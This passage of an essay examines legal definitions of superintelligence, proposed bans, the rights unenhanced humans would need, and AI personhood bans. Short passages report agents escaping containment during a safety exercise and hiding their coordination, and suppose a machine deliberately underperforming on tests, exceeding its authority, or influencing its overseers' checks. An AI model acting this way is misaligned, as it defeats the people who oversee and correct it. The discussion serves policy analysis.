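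Definitions based on ability also depend on which humans the machine is compared with. Good chose the cleverest person at each activity, a far higher standard than the average person. Enhancement could raise the standard further. If some of the farmer's neighbours had greatly enhanced minds, a machine far beyond his abilities might not greatly exceed "human" performance, and the law would stop protecting him from it. A definition meant to protect unenhanced people should therefore use them as the comparison.

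### Definitions by danger

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, defines it by the damage a system can do to national security rather than by how intelligent the system is. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government won't back it, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

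A definition like this is based on what the townspeople have reason to fear. They need to know whether the police could stop a machine from seizing the dam, but they don't mind if it writes better poems than they do.

This is very hard to test. Examiners can safely test a machine's mathematics, but not its ability to overthrow a government. The result would also depend on the machine's surroundings. The same program might be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous once somebody connected it to the electricity grid. An unchanged program might even stop counting as a superintelligence if the police bought better software.

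ControlAI's draft deals with this partly by regulating four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Companies can test for these skills before a machine can defeat an army, but many machines that could never do so will also have at least one of them.

Sobel has also proposed a narrower definition in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. It defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system apparently has to meet all three conditions, so one its owner could firmly control wouldn't count, even if the owner used it to attack the country.

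Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that nobody could keep such control, because a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would be "a threat actor in its own right", not a weapon that a country could wield. If he is right, the gap matters only for less capable machines, which owners can control and could use against the valley.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Two American legislators, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combined the two approaches in a bill they announced on 3 September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of their plan, count an AI system as superintelligent if it meets either of these conditions:

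- It can "match or exceed" what humans can do in a wide variety of mental work, or somebody could easily modify it so that it could.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The obvious objection to the first condition is that it describes human-level AI. A program exactly as good as an ordinary office worker at a broad range of tasks would match human performance without exceeding it. Its developers could still go to prison for up to 20 years, and the company could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

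A supporter could reply that human-level software wouldn't stay at a human level for long. Anyone with enough hardware could run it faster or make a million copies, which might produce what Bostrom calls speed or collective superintelligence without improving the program. This is a good reason to draw the line low. But if a law bans human-level AI, the ban should be explicit, because many people who want to ban superintelligence may not want to ban human-level AI.

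Sanders and Casar introduced the bill itself, S. 5493, on 23 September, and the wording seems to have changed. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's first condition as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) similarly describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". On these accounts, matching humans is no longer enough, but a system doesn't have to exceed them by much, so the threshold is still far below Good's or Bostrom's.

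Another part of the bill covers many more systems. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, the step that would set off Good's explosion. Roll Call reports that others include the capacity to deceive humans and the capacity to modify the system's own functions.

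Reason objects that the bill would ban systems already in use. This is a fair reading, since Sanders and Casar themselves said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, though some supporters would welcome such a ban. The trait of deceiving humans could cover especially many systems, because a program that can bluff at poker can deceive humans.

The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would instead apply to systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, above that threshold. Regulators could check the amount of computation more easily than they could check intelligence. But it doesn't measure what a system can do, and better training methods could produce a dangerous system below the threshold.

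### Machines, companies, swarms and enhanced people

The table applies the definitions to several cases. The fourth and fifth columns use the two versions of Sanders and Casar's first condition.

| Case | Good | Bostrom | Matches humans across a broad range | Beats humans in most domains | Can disempower humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest AI of late 2026 | No | Probably not yet | Yes | Arguably | Probably not |
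| Large company | Not a machine | No | Not an AI system | Not an AI system | Not an AI system |
| Nuclear-armed state | Not a machine | No | Not an AI system | Not an AI system | Perhaps, but not an AI system |
| Swarm of ordinary agents | If it counts as one machine | If it performs well enough together | If it counts as one system | If it counts as one system | If it counts as one system and is powerful enough |
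| Greatly enhanced human | Not a machine | Yes | No, but an implant might count | No, but an implant might count | No, but an implant might count |

The strongest current systems can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they are improving quickly. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But Bostrom's definition also covers work where nobody can specify in advance what success would look like, so progress on well-specified tasks alone doesn't meet it.

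Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* doesn't count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, even though a large company can do things that no individual can, such as design and build an airliner. It excludes them because they aren't intellects and are worse than one person at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

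A definition of superintelligence that excludes companies and governments leaves out some serious threats to people. Such institutions can do serious harm without any unusual intelligence. In 1965, the city of Liverpool flooded a Welsh valley, including the village of Capel Celyn, to make a reservoir. Parliament had approved the plan without a single Welsh MP voting for it.

The distinction between a company and an AI system may also become unclear. If the company upstream replaced its staff one by one with software, it might eventually consist of nothing but AI agents and a registered office. A court would then need to decide whether to treat it as a company that owned many AI systems or as one very large system.

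A swarm of AI agents raises the same problem without a company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents tried to hide their coordination.

If a court had to test each agent separately, a developer could stay under any threshold by dividing the work among more agents. It would be better to treat agents as one system whenever they coordinate on a task, even if nobody designed them to work together, because the damage to the victim is the same either way.

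A greatly enhanced woman could be a superintelligence on Bostrom's definition, which doesn't depend on what an intellect is made of. The legal definitions exclude her, but they might include part of her. The farmer whose surgeons replaced most of his brain with electronics is a worrying example. If the electronics work, they match human performance across a broad range of tasks. If they also count as an AI system, they would be an illegal superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's summary, and the government would have to supervise their destruction.

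The farmer is less likely to count as superintelligent under the wording "beats human performance", at least until he upgrades. He is even less likely to count under ControlAI's draft because he can't defeat the police, although his electronics probably meet its definition of an AI system, since they adapt in ways their developers didn't fully specify.

### Intelligence, consciousness, moral status and power

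These definitions describe how well a system thinks or what it could do to people. None of them requires a superintelligence to feel anything or to count morally. Intelligence, consciousness, moral status and power are different properties, and a being can have some without the others.

A newborn is conscious, and nearly everyone believes she has full moral status, but she can't solve problems or make anyone obey her. A highly intelligent program on an isolated computer has almost no power if nobody reads its answers. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army, although its officers weren't cleverer than the people they ruled. Like other companies, it presumably had neither feelings nor moral status.

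A superintelligent program could have the company's power and far greater intelligence, yet feel nothing and have no moral status. If the valley's law protected humans only in conflicts with beings of higher moral status, it wouldn't apply if this program took the dam.

A law that applied only to conscious machines would fail in the same way. It would also be very hard to enforce, because the company would have every reason to deny that its machines were conscious, and nobody could prove otherwise.

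A machine may not need self-awareness to pursue an objective. A chess program pursues checkmate, and few people think it is aware of doing so. Politicians sometimes conflate these properties. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Rep. Sherman, warns that hardly anyone is researching how to ensure that AI doesn't become "self-aware, with its own ambitions and objectives". Even if researchers prevented self-awareness, the machines might be just as dangerous.

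Intelligence can help a system gain power, and ControlAI's four precursor skills are all ways this could happen. A clever system might, for instance, persuade an engineer to give it a dam's passwords. But people can also give a system power directly, so a mediocre program that already ran the dam could do more harm than a brilliant one that had to break in.

It would also be wrong to infer a machine's moral status from its power. Sanders and Casar would have a new agency supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence. ControlAI's draft would require courts to order the destruction of models involved in an offence, including copies and backups, unless they were needed as evidence or for an investigation. If such a machine had the moral status of a person, destroying it would be like killing someone because her parents broke the law by having her.

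The authorities could still switch the machine off and keep a copy under guard, which would remove most of the danger without permanently ending anything. But someone might steal the copy, and the more dangerous the machine, the stronger the case for destroying it. Lawmakers who require destruction should at least let a court consider both questions.

### Whether protection needs the word

Lawmakers could write a protection that applies once a system reaches a certain level of ability, such as a ban on superintelligence. They could also write one that binds everyone from the start, such as a rule that nobody may force a person from her home for someone else's benefit.

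A trigger allows for much stricter rules because they apply only to machines that meet it. Twenty years in prison may be a reasonable penalty for building a machine that could disempower humanity, but it would be absurd for writing ordinary software. A ban can also prevent the machine from existing, whereas a right to stay in one's home mainly gives residents grounds to object once somebody threatens their homes. A court ruling in their favor would do little good if the machine could defeat the police sent to enforce it.

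However, a triggered protection needs a reliable trigger. The company could dispute the test results or stop development just short of the threshold. A sufficiently capable machine might recognise the test and deliberately do badly. The townspeople could lose the dam before the lawyers agreed on how to classify the machine.

Protections triggered by an AI's intelligence would not cover some threats. Millions of digital minds of ordinary ability could outvote the townspeople, and super-beneficiaries could have strong claims to the dam's electricity without being especially clever. If the law gave people a right to their homes only against superintelligences, a company might argue that lawmakers had meant to let less capable machines take those homes.

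A right that holds against anyone avoids these disputes, because the farmer doesn't have to prove that whoever wants his land is intelligent, conscious or artificial. It would also protect him from an enhanced neighbour, a swarm of agents or a city that wanted a reservoir. And it would apply now, so courts could gain experience with it before the hardest cases arrived.

But such a right has to be acceptable to everyone. A law against taking a farmer's job by working for less would be intolerable if it applied to other people, though it might be reasonable if it applied to software that costs almost nothing to run. Some protections therefore make sense only if they restrict machines and not people.

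Protections against AI don't necessarily have to single out superintelligent systems. Sobel, who introduced the British ban, also chairs the committee behind UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). He says people should know when AI is used in decisions that affect them and be able to seek redress when something goes wrong. These protections would help a farmer even if a very simple program had wrongly cut off his benefits.

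The law on dams already combines both approaches. A dam owner may not carelessly drown a farmer, whatever the dam's size, but many countries require special inspections only for dams above a certain size. If an owner passes off a large dam as a small one, the farmer loses the benefit of the inspections, but the law still protects him from being carelessly drowned. An AI law could similarly use a definition of superintelligence to decide which systems need a licence or are too dangerous to build, without making anyone's right to life or a home depend on it. A mistake about the definition could still lead to deaths, but killing people would remain illegal.

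## The rights that protection would require

The people of the valley want to stay there unenhanced, and the company upstream wants the valley floor for more computers. Suppose the valley's people can write a list of rights into law before the company acts. A ban on killing them would be an obvious start, but the company could still get the land in many other ways.

### Four kinds of right

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) noticed that people use the word "right" for four different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* describes them in detail. A farmer who owns a field has all four:

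- A claim puts somebody else under a duty to the person who holds it. The farmer has a claim that his neighbour stay off the field, so the neighbour has a duty to him to stay off.
- A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty. The farmer may walk across the field because he has no duty not to.
- A power is the ability to change someone's legal position. If the farmer sells the field, he gives the buyer his claims and liberties.
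- An immunity is the absence of somebody else's power. If the neighbour signs a paper selling the field, nothing happens, because he has no power to sell it.

Hohfeld thought the central meaning of "right" was a claim. Course notes from Pomona College quote his 1913 example, which was about keeping someone off another person's land.

A law that merely allowed people to stay unenhanced would give them only a liberty. Anyone has the same kind of right to sit in an empty cinema seat, and it is no help once somebody else has sat down. Unenhanced people could legally refuse an implant, but an employer could legally fire them for refusing. To prevent that, they would need a claim, which is a right that would put the employer under a duty not to fire them.

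### An immunity against losing legal status

Claims, liberties and powers last only until somebody with the power to remove them does so. Suppose the law gives every person a claim not to be killed, and a later legislature redefines "person" as a being that can pass a reasoning test too hard for any unenhanced human. The ban on killing is still in force, but it no longer covers the townspeople. They could lose their farms and their right to sue in the same vote.

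Governments have done similar things before. In 1935, Germany's Reich Citizenship Law turned Jews from citizens into subjects without political rights. Over the next few years, further decrees took away their professions, businesses and homes. The officials who carried out these decrees were obeying German law.

The most important right on the list is therefore an immunity, which means that nobody can lower the legal status of anyone the law counts as human. Without it, a legislature could vote to take away the other rights. This legal immunity differs from immunity to permissible harm, a moral protection that supra-persons might weaken. Even if philosophers proved that supra-persons outranked humans, a legislature without the power to lower humans' legal status couldn't act on the proof.

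The closest thing to this immunity in existing law is Article 16 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which gives everyone a right to recognition as a person before the law. States may not suspend this right even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. But a state could recognise everyone as a person and still create a class of higher persons whose interests always came first, so the immunity would also have to rule out giving humans weaker basic rights because other beings are more capable.

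People should not be able to give up their legal status, because a hungry person might sell it for food. They must still be able to waive particular claims, since otherwise no surgeon could operate on them, but waiving a claim leaves their legal status unchanged.

This immunity would burden other beings very little. It gives the townspeople no electricity, and it doesn't stop anyone from granting rights to digital minds. The main drawback is that future legislatures lose an option. They might try to regain that option by replacing the whole constitution. Germany's present constitution forbids amendments that affect the principle of human dignity, but a new constitution might not contain that rule.

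### Life, body and mind

The same covenant forbids arbitrary killing, and it forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent. Everyone can respect these claims by leaving the townspeople alone, which uses none of the dam's output. But supra-persons might lose some medical discoveries, and enforcement costs money. The Encyclopedia notes that protecting people from assault may take more resources than a welfare system.

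The company could obey the ban on killing and still empty the valley of people. It might sell the town less and less electricity, until the hospital's machines began to fail every winter. Each death would look like the result of a shortage. So whoever runs the water, the power and the hospital needs a duty to keep people alive, in addition to everyone's duty not to kill them. Consent can also be given without much freedom, as when a woman joins a dangerous drug trial because she has no other way to feed her children.

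Uploading might be a kinder way for the company to clear the valley. It could offer each resident centuries of life as software in exchange for their farm and a brain scan. Some people would gladly accept. Others would doubt that the upload would really be them, or that it would feel anything, and if the scan destroyed the brain, the decision would be irreversible. Residents need a right not to have their minds copied or altered without their consent.

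Chile added something like this to its constitution in October 2021. *Law No. 21.383* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the Republic of Chile, requires scientific and technological development to respect "life and physical and mental integrity", and requires legislators to protect brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, one of the senators who had proposed the amendment.

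In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology, meaning devices and procedures that interact with the nervous system. According to a guide by three of UNESCO's national commissions, it prohibits explicit and implicit coercion to use neurotechnology and requires that workers be able to opt out at any time. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that governments should prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use it for enhancement. The recommendation is non-binding guidance, according to UN News (2025), and its definition of neurotechnology doesn't obviously include gene editing.

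A right to refuse enhancement would most likely become worthless through indirect pressure. No law requires anyone to own a smartphone, but a driver may be able to pay for parking only through an app. Similarly, if banks, clinics and buses all required a brain implant, people could legally refuse one but would lose access to those services. Essential services would therefore need to be required to serve people without implants, and their other customers would probably pay for it.

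Refusing enhancement can sometimes reasonably have consequences, though. If pilots with implants crashed far less often, passengers could insist that their pilot have one. Unenhanced people should be able to make a living, but they needn't have a right to fly passenger planes.

### Having unenhanced children

A right to have unenhanced children is harder to defend, because the children bear many of the disadvantages. If most people could expect to live for centuries, a boy whose parents had refused him the necessary enhancement would have a real grievance. Courts in many countries already overrule parents who refuse a blood transfusion for a dying child.

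Without the right, however, a community of unenhanced people could disappear within a lifetime. Officials could classify ordinary human memory as a disability and order parents to have their children treated for it, without openly banning unenhanced children.

The 1966 covenant includes a right to found a family but doesn't mention genes. The UNESCO recommendation is more specific about devices. According to the national commissions' guide, healthy children with full cognitive function should not use neurotechnology just to improve performance. This guidance would help parents who want to refuse an implant for a healthy child, but it would frustrate those who want one. Governments might drop it once implants were common.

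A reasonable compromise would require parents to accept treatment for diseases but let them refuse anything that took a child beyond ordinary human health. The child could then choose enhancement as an adult. This works for implants, but some genetic changes may be possible only in an embryo, and whether parents accepted or refused those, their decision would be permanent.

If parents declined an implant for their child, the government would have a duty not to punish them or take the child away, and schools would have a duty to teach the child. Without the duty to teach, a school could respect the family's choice and still give every lesson at a speed that only children with implants could follow.

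### Enough to live on

If digital workers push wages below what a human needs, the townspeople will need food and shelter that don't depend on having a job. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, also from 1966, recognises everyone's right to an adequate standard of living, including food, clothing and housing. It places the duty on governments. (The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.)

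The government would have to raise the money, most plausibly by taxing the machines' owners. This right takes more from others than a ban on killing does, since the energy that sustains one person might sustain many digital minds.

A government could easily follow the wording of a promise to meet people's basic needs without meeting them. It could pay everyone $1,000 a month and do nothing as the price of heating rose tenfold. It could offer free meals and a bed, but only in a dormitory 500 miles from their homes, or only to people who accepted an implant. A better law would guarantee amounts of food, water and energy instead of money, require delivery where people live, and forbid any condition about enhancement.

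### Why owning the valley is not enough

The townspeople might think that nobody can make them leave if they own the valley. The farmer's ownership includes all four kinds of right that Hohfeld identified, and everyone has a duty to respect it. It prevents others from using the land, no matter how much more they would gain from it than he does. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to own property, but neither of the 1966 covenants does.

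Suppose the farm earns $40,000 a year before property tax and electricity, and computing companies then start bidding for land and power nearby. The figures in the table are invented, based on land prices rising twentyfold and electricity prices tenfold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of the farm | $300,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Property tax at 1 per cent | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| Electricity, 20,000 kilowatt-hours | $3,000 | $30,000 |
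| Left from $40,000 | $34,000 | –$50,000 |

Either bill alone would ruin the farm. The tax is more than the farm earns, and the electricity takes three-quarters of its earnings. The farmer is now a multimillionaire on paper, which would delight him if he cared only about money. But he can't pay the bills for long without selling land, and if all ten thousand people sell up, they will no longer have a town. As neighbours leave, the school and the shop close, which gives everyone else another reason to go.

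A government could also force the farmer to sell. As the Encyclopedia notes, an owner's immunity may not entirely block the state's power to take property. The US Constitution allows this for "public use". In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), a Connecticut city wanted people's homes for a development plan meant to bring jobs and tax revenue. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted "public use" as "public purpose", deferred to the city's judgement of what the public needed, and ruled for the city five to four. According to the O'Connor Institute's page on the case, the developer then failed to get financing and abandoned the project, leaving an empty lot.

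The U.S. Supreme Court does not allow a government to take one owner's land solely to give it to another private owner, even if it pays fairly. But a government could probably still take land for a data centre that paid local taxes, because raising revenue would be a further purpose. If digital minds counted as members of the public, their own need for the land might also be a public purpose.

Some homeowners in Georgia already face a forced sale. CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* reports that the utility Georgia Power needs more than 300 parcels of land for a new transmission line. The company estimates that 70 to 80 per cent of the line's power will help serve data centres. The rest will meet growing demand from homes and businesses, so it is hard to argue that the line has no public purpose.

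Different rules could close these gaps. Tax authorities could value the farm as farmland, as many American states already do, instead of by what a computing company would pay for it. The law could require utilities to sell every household a basic amount of power and water at an affordable price before selling the rest to the highest bidder. It could also give the town a right to refuse removal to make way for computing, whatever compensation the government offered.

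All of these rules depend on somebody still being able to enforce the law. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a conflict over energy, land or minerals might lead sufficiently capable AI to disregard human property rights and run the economy itself. It could then set people's incomes at any level, perhaps zero.

### Land and a habitable environment

Money doesn't always make up for losing a place. In 1980, the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken in 1877 despite a treaty. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

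Both 1966 covenants state that "in no case may a people be deprived of its own means of subsistence". The UN's 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is not binding, also rules out relocating indigenous peoples without their free, prior and informed consent. The townspeople might not count as an indigenous people, in which case lawmakers would have to extend this consent requirement to them.

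A right to land would do little to protect people unless the land stayed habitable. A company could let every family in a valley keep its house and still make the valley unlivable by diverting the river or letting waste heat dry out the fields. The duty to keep land habitable must also cover distant activities, since a large enough computing industry could change the climate from the other side of the world.

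This right may require other beings to give up more than any other right on the list, because they would have to leave useful land and energy alone. The sacrifice per person protected would be especially large in a thinly populated valley. It would be much smaller if the AI economy moved into space, as *Redistributive Policies* notes some people expect.

### Political voice and self-government

The farmer can refuse to sell his field, but he can't stop his neighbours from selling theirs. A local government can make a rule for the whole valley. Native American tribes are using this kind of authority now. *Data center near Yellowstone River would cause “irreparable harm,” Native activist says* (Ironcloud, 2026) reports that the Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council voted to ban data centres. *Data Centers in Indian Country* (Turtle Talk, 2026) reports that some other tribes have embraced them, and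 others have imposed moratoria while they study the issue.

A tribe's ban on data centers doesn't bind a company that builds just outside the tribe's land and draws on the same river. Gabay (2026), in *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands*, describes Indigenous leaders seeking outside help against an industry that needs vast amounts of land, energy and water.

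The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives citizens the right to vote, and both covenants recognise a people's right to self-determination. An equal vote wouldn't protect the townspeople if digital minds outnumbered them. The townspeople need the final say on a few matters, such as their own legal status and the use of the valley. They don't need half the votes on everything, and much of politics may become too complex for them to follow. Digital minds would have less influence over those few matters than their numbers would otherwise give them, which seems fair if digital minds have similar control over their own affairs.

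Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence with authority over only a limited set of problems and describes three ways those limits could give way:

- Legislators see how well the machine is doing and freely hand over more.
- The machine exceeds its authority in a crisis, and people approve this afterwards because it worked.
- Problems overlap, so a machine in charge of one has a reason to get involved in others.

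The townspeople might vote for each of these transfers and eventually be left electing a council that decided only minor matters, such as where to plant flowers. Each transfer could expire after ten years unless they renewed it, but that would help only if someone in the town still knew how to run the water supply by then.

### Reasons a human can understand and contest

Suppose the council's software orders the farmer to leave and nobody can tell him why. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people some protection against decisions made entirely by software if these have legal or similarly serious effects. Under some of the exceptions, a person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the result. The organisation that uses the software must provide these protections.

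An organisation could satisfy such a rule by paying someone to press "approve" a thousand times a day. A machine could also produce a simple, plausible explanation that had little to do with how it reached the decision.

Rost thinks a deeper problem is that a superintelligence might use reasoning that no human could ever follow. A sufficiently diligent reader could follow even a judge's 200-page opinion, because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. If a superintelligence had to stick to reasoning that people understand, it would lose the advantage that made anyone want its decisions.

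People could judge the machine by its results instead, as patients do with drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost replies that this works only if people can check the authority's record for themselves. A superintelligence could anticipate and influence the measures they used to check it.

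It would make sense to require more justification when more is at stake. A machine could time the traffic lights without giving reasons. To remove the farmer from his home or cut off his benefits, it would have to give grounds that a human judge could test, and it would lose the case if it couldn't provide them. As a result, other people would have to accept slower and sometimes worse decisions.

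### What the Pro-Human AI Declaration covers

In March 2026, a coalition of American religious groups, unions, campaigners and AI researchers published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. The coalition wrote it during several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute. The institute, a think tank that campaigns for restrictions on AI, is named under the declaration's preamble.

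The signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Another 904 people and 313 organisations have signed. In the document version that the Future of Life Institute released, the signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so some may reject individual ones.

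The declaration calls for humans to stay in control of AI and for powerful systems to have an off-switch. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Companies would be legally responsible for harm, and AI systems could not become legal persons. The table compares the declaration's principles with the rights the valley needs.

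| Right | What the declaration offers |
|---|---|
| Immunity against lower legal status | Nothing direct, though it denies legal personhood to AI |
| Life and bodily integrity | Off-switches, safety tests and criminal penalties for catastrophic harm |
| Refusing enhancement or uploading | No principle, though the preamble criticises those who want to alter humanity |
| Having unenhanced children | Protection from harmful AI products, but not from pressure to enhance |
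| Subsistence | Broadly shared prosperity, without a guaranteed minimum |
| Property | Control over personal data only |
| Land and a habitable environment | Nothing |
| Political voice | Democratic support for major changes, and no irreversible loss of control over the future |
| Reasons people can contest | Human power to override AI, and a way to find out why it caused harm, but no individual right of appeal |

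Most of the principles restrict AI systems and the companies that make them. This is a sensible way to deal with dangerous products, but it would not protect the valley. A company could keep its machines under complete human control, share its profits widely and still persuade the government to take the farmer's land.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Eighty per cent preferred an approach that kept humans in charge, and 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated development. The proposed prohibition on superintelligence had the agreement of 69 per cent, while 9 per cent disagreed. The institute published the poll and presumably commissioned it, although its write-up doesn't identify a sponsor or a polling firm.

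The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the popular option combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and accountability for companies. A parent who cared only about chatbots and children had reason to choose it. The narrower questions are more informative. For example, 85 per cent agreed that people should have both the right and the practical ability to direct AI systems and overrule them. The popular option also had majority support among both Trump voters (73 per cent) and Kamala Harris voters (89 per cent). But the published results include nothing about land, enhancement or legal personhood for AI, so they don't show whether voters would support most of the rights on the valley's list.

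### Protected like a pet

The townspeople could be safe, well fed and free from pressure to enhance themselves because a superintelligence had decided to keep them that way. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that such people would be slaves, however well the machines treated them.

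He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks freedom means not being dominated by anyone. One person dominates another if she can interfere in his choices without having to take account of his interests as he sees them, even if she never interferes. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could at any moment. The slave lacks what Pettit calls "antipower", some power of his own over those who govern his life.

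A right to food gives the farmer enough to eat as long as the machine respects it. Non-domination would also require that he have some recourse if the machine stopped respecting it. Sparrow argues that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can contest its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. He doubts that humans could ever overthrow a superintelligence. He thinks the machine would have to be unable to act against their interests, because even if it never wanted to harm them, they would still depend on what it wanted. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine.

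Pettit also offers an informal test: whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. The townspeople would probably fail it, because they would have good reason to please the machine.

Rost similarly concludes that a legal right to override a superintelligence is worth little if nobody can use it. When an ordinary institution dominates people, they can rewrite its mandate or replace its officials. These remedies don't work when the domination comes from a superintelligence's greater ability.

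Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that some domination may be acceptable. Nobody could overthrow God either, so by Sparrow's reasoning people should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck also imagines humans, corrupted by luxury, setting out to destroy or dominate every alien civilisation that might rival them. He argues that a superintelligence that could stop them would be better than one that couldn't. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have under a ruler that interferes only when it is right to do so.

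The example shows that humans shouldn't be free to do whatever they like, but a power to stop people from wiping out others is much narrower than a power over where they live and whether they have children. Luck's argument also depends on the ruler being good, and he isn't very confident that a friendly superintelligence would be.

Luck also draws a comparison with parents, who arguably can't raise children well without some power to interfere that the children can't control. He accepts that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are. Another difference is that unenhanced humans would remain under a superintelligence's guardianship for life, while children grow up and good parents prepare them to manage without supervision.

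A ward can have a good life. Ruth, who can't plan for tomorrow because of a severe cognitive disability, may be happy with a sister who makes most decisions for her. If the sister stole from her, a neighbour could complain and a court could appoint someone else. A pet has much less protection of this kind, and a human under an all-powerful machine might have none.

Something similar might be possible for the townspeople if power were split among several AI systems. Rost suggests that systems that checked one another would at least avoid a single point of failure. If one mistreated the farmer, another could overrule it. He would still depend on machines he couldn't control, and they might agree to take the valley.

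## Legal personhood and what would make protection hold

Suppose the townspeople get every right on their list into law, and thirty years later the machines upstream are stronger than the police and the army. The farmer's deed is still registered, but it will protect him only if whoever could take the land has some reason not to.

Lawmakers could try to stop machines from gaining too much power by denying them legal rights. Or they could let machines own property, in the hope that the machines would rather trade than fight. Some people expect humans to be safe as long as machines need the same laws, while others would rather build machines that want people to be protected.

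### Keeping legal personhood for humans

Four US states have banned legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. According to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators have introduced such bills in 12 states since 2022.

AI systems had no legal rights in those four states before the bans, so little changed immediately. The bans mainly stop judges from granting rights later, which could matter because American law develops by analogy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects some form of AI personhood eventually and thinks lawyers could build a plausible case for it on the rights corporations already have.

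Newer bills are more specific. Ohio's House Bill 469 would stop AI systems from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). Missouri's *HB 1746* would also declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. In Tennessee, the sponsors complained that companies had appointed robots as chief executives (Tennessee House GOP, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). The state's House passed the ban 93 to 2, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

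Bans have not succeeded everywhere. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. Ohio's bill had several committee hearings in late 2025. Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported in November that the state would probably pass no AI rules before the year ended, in which case the bill would lapse with the legislative session. The idea appeals to some Democrats as well as Republicans. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Democratic legislator in Kentucky announced a bill in September to prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

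#### For and against the bans

In *Should AIs be people too?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) supports the bans mainly because AI systems are so easy to copy that they could outvote people. If they had a right to free speech, they could also flood public debate at almost no cost and sue to overturn even a requirement to label their output.

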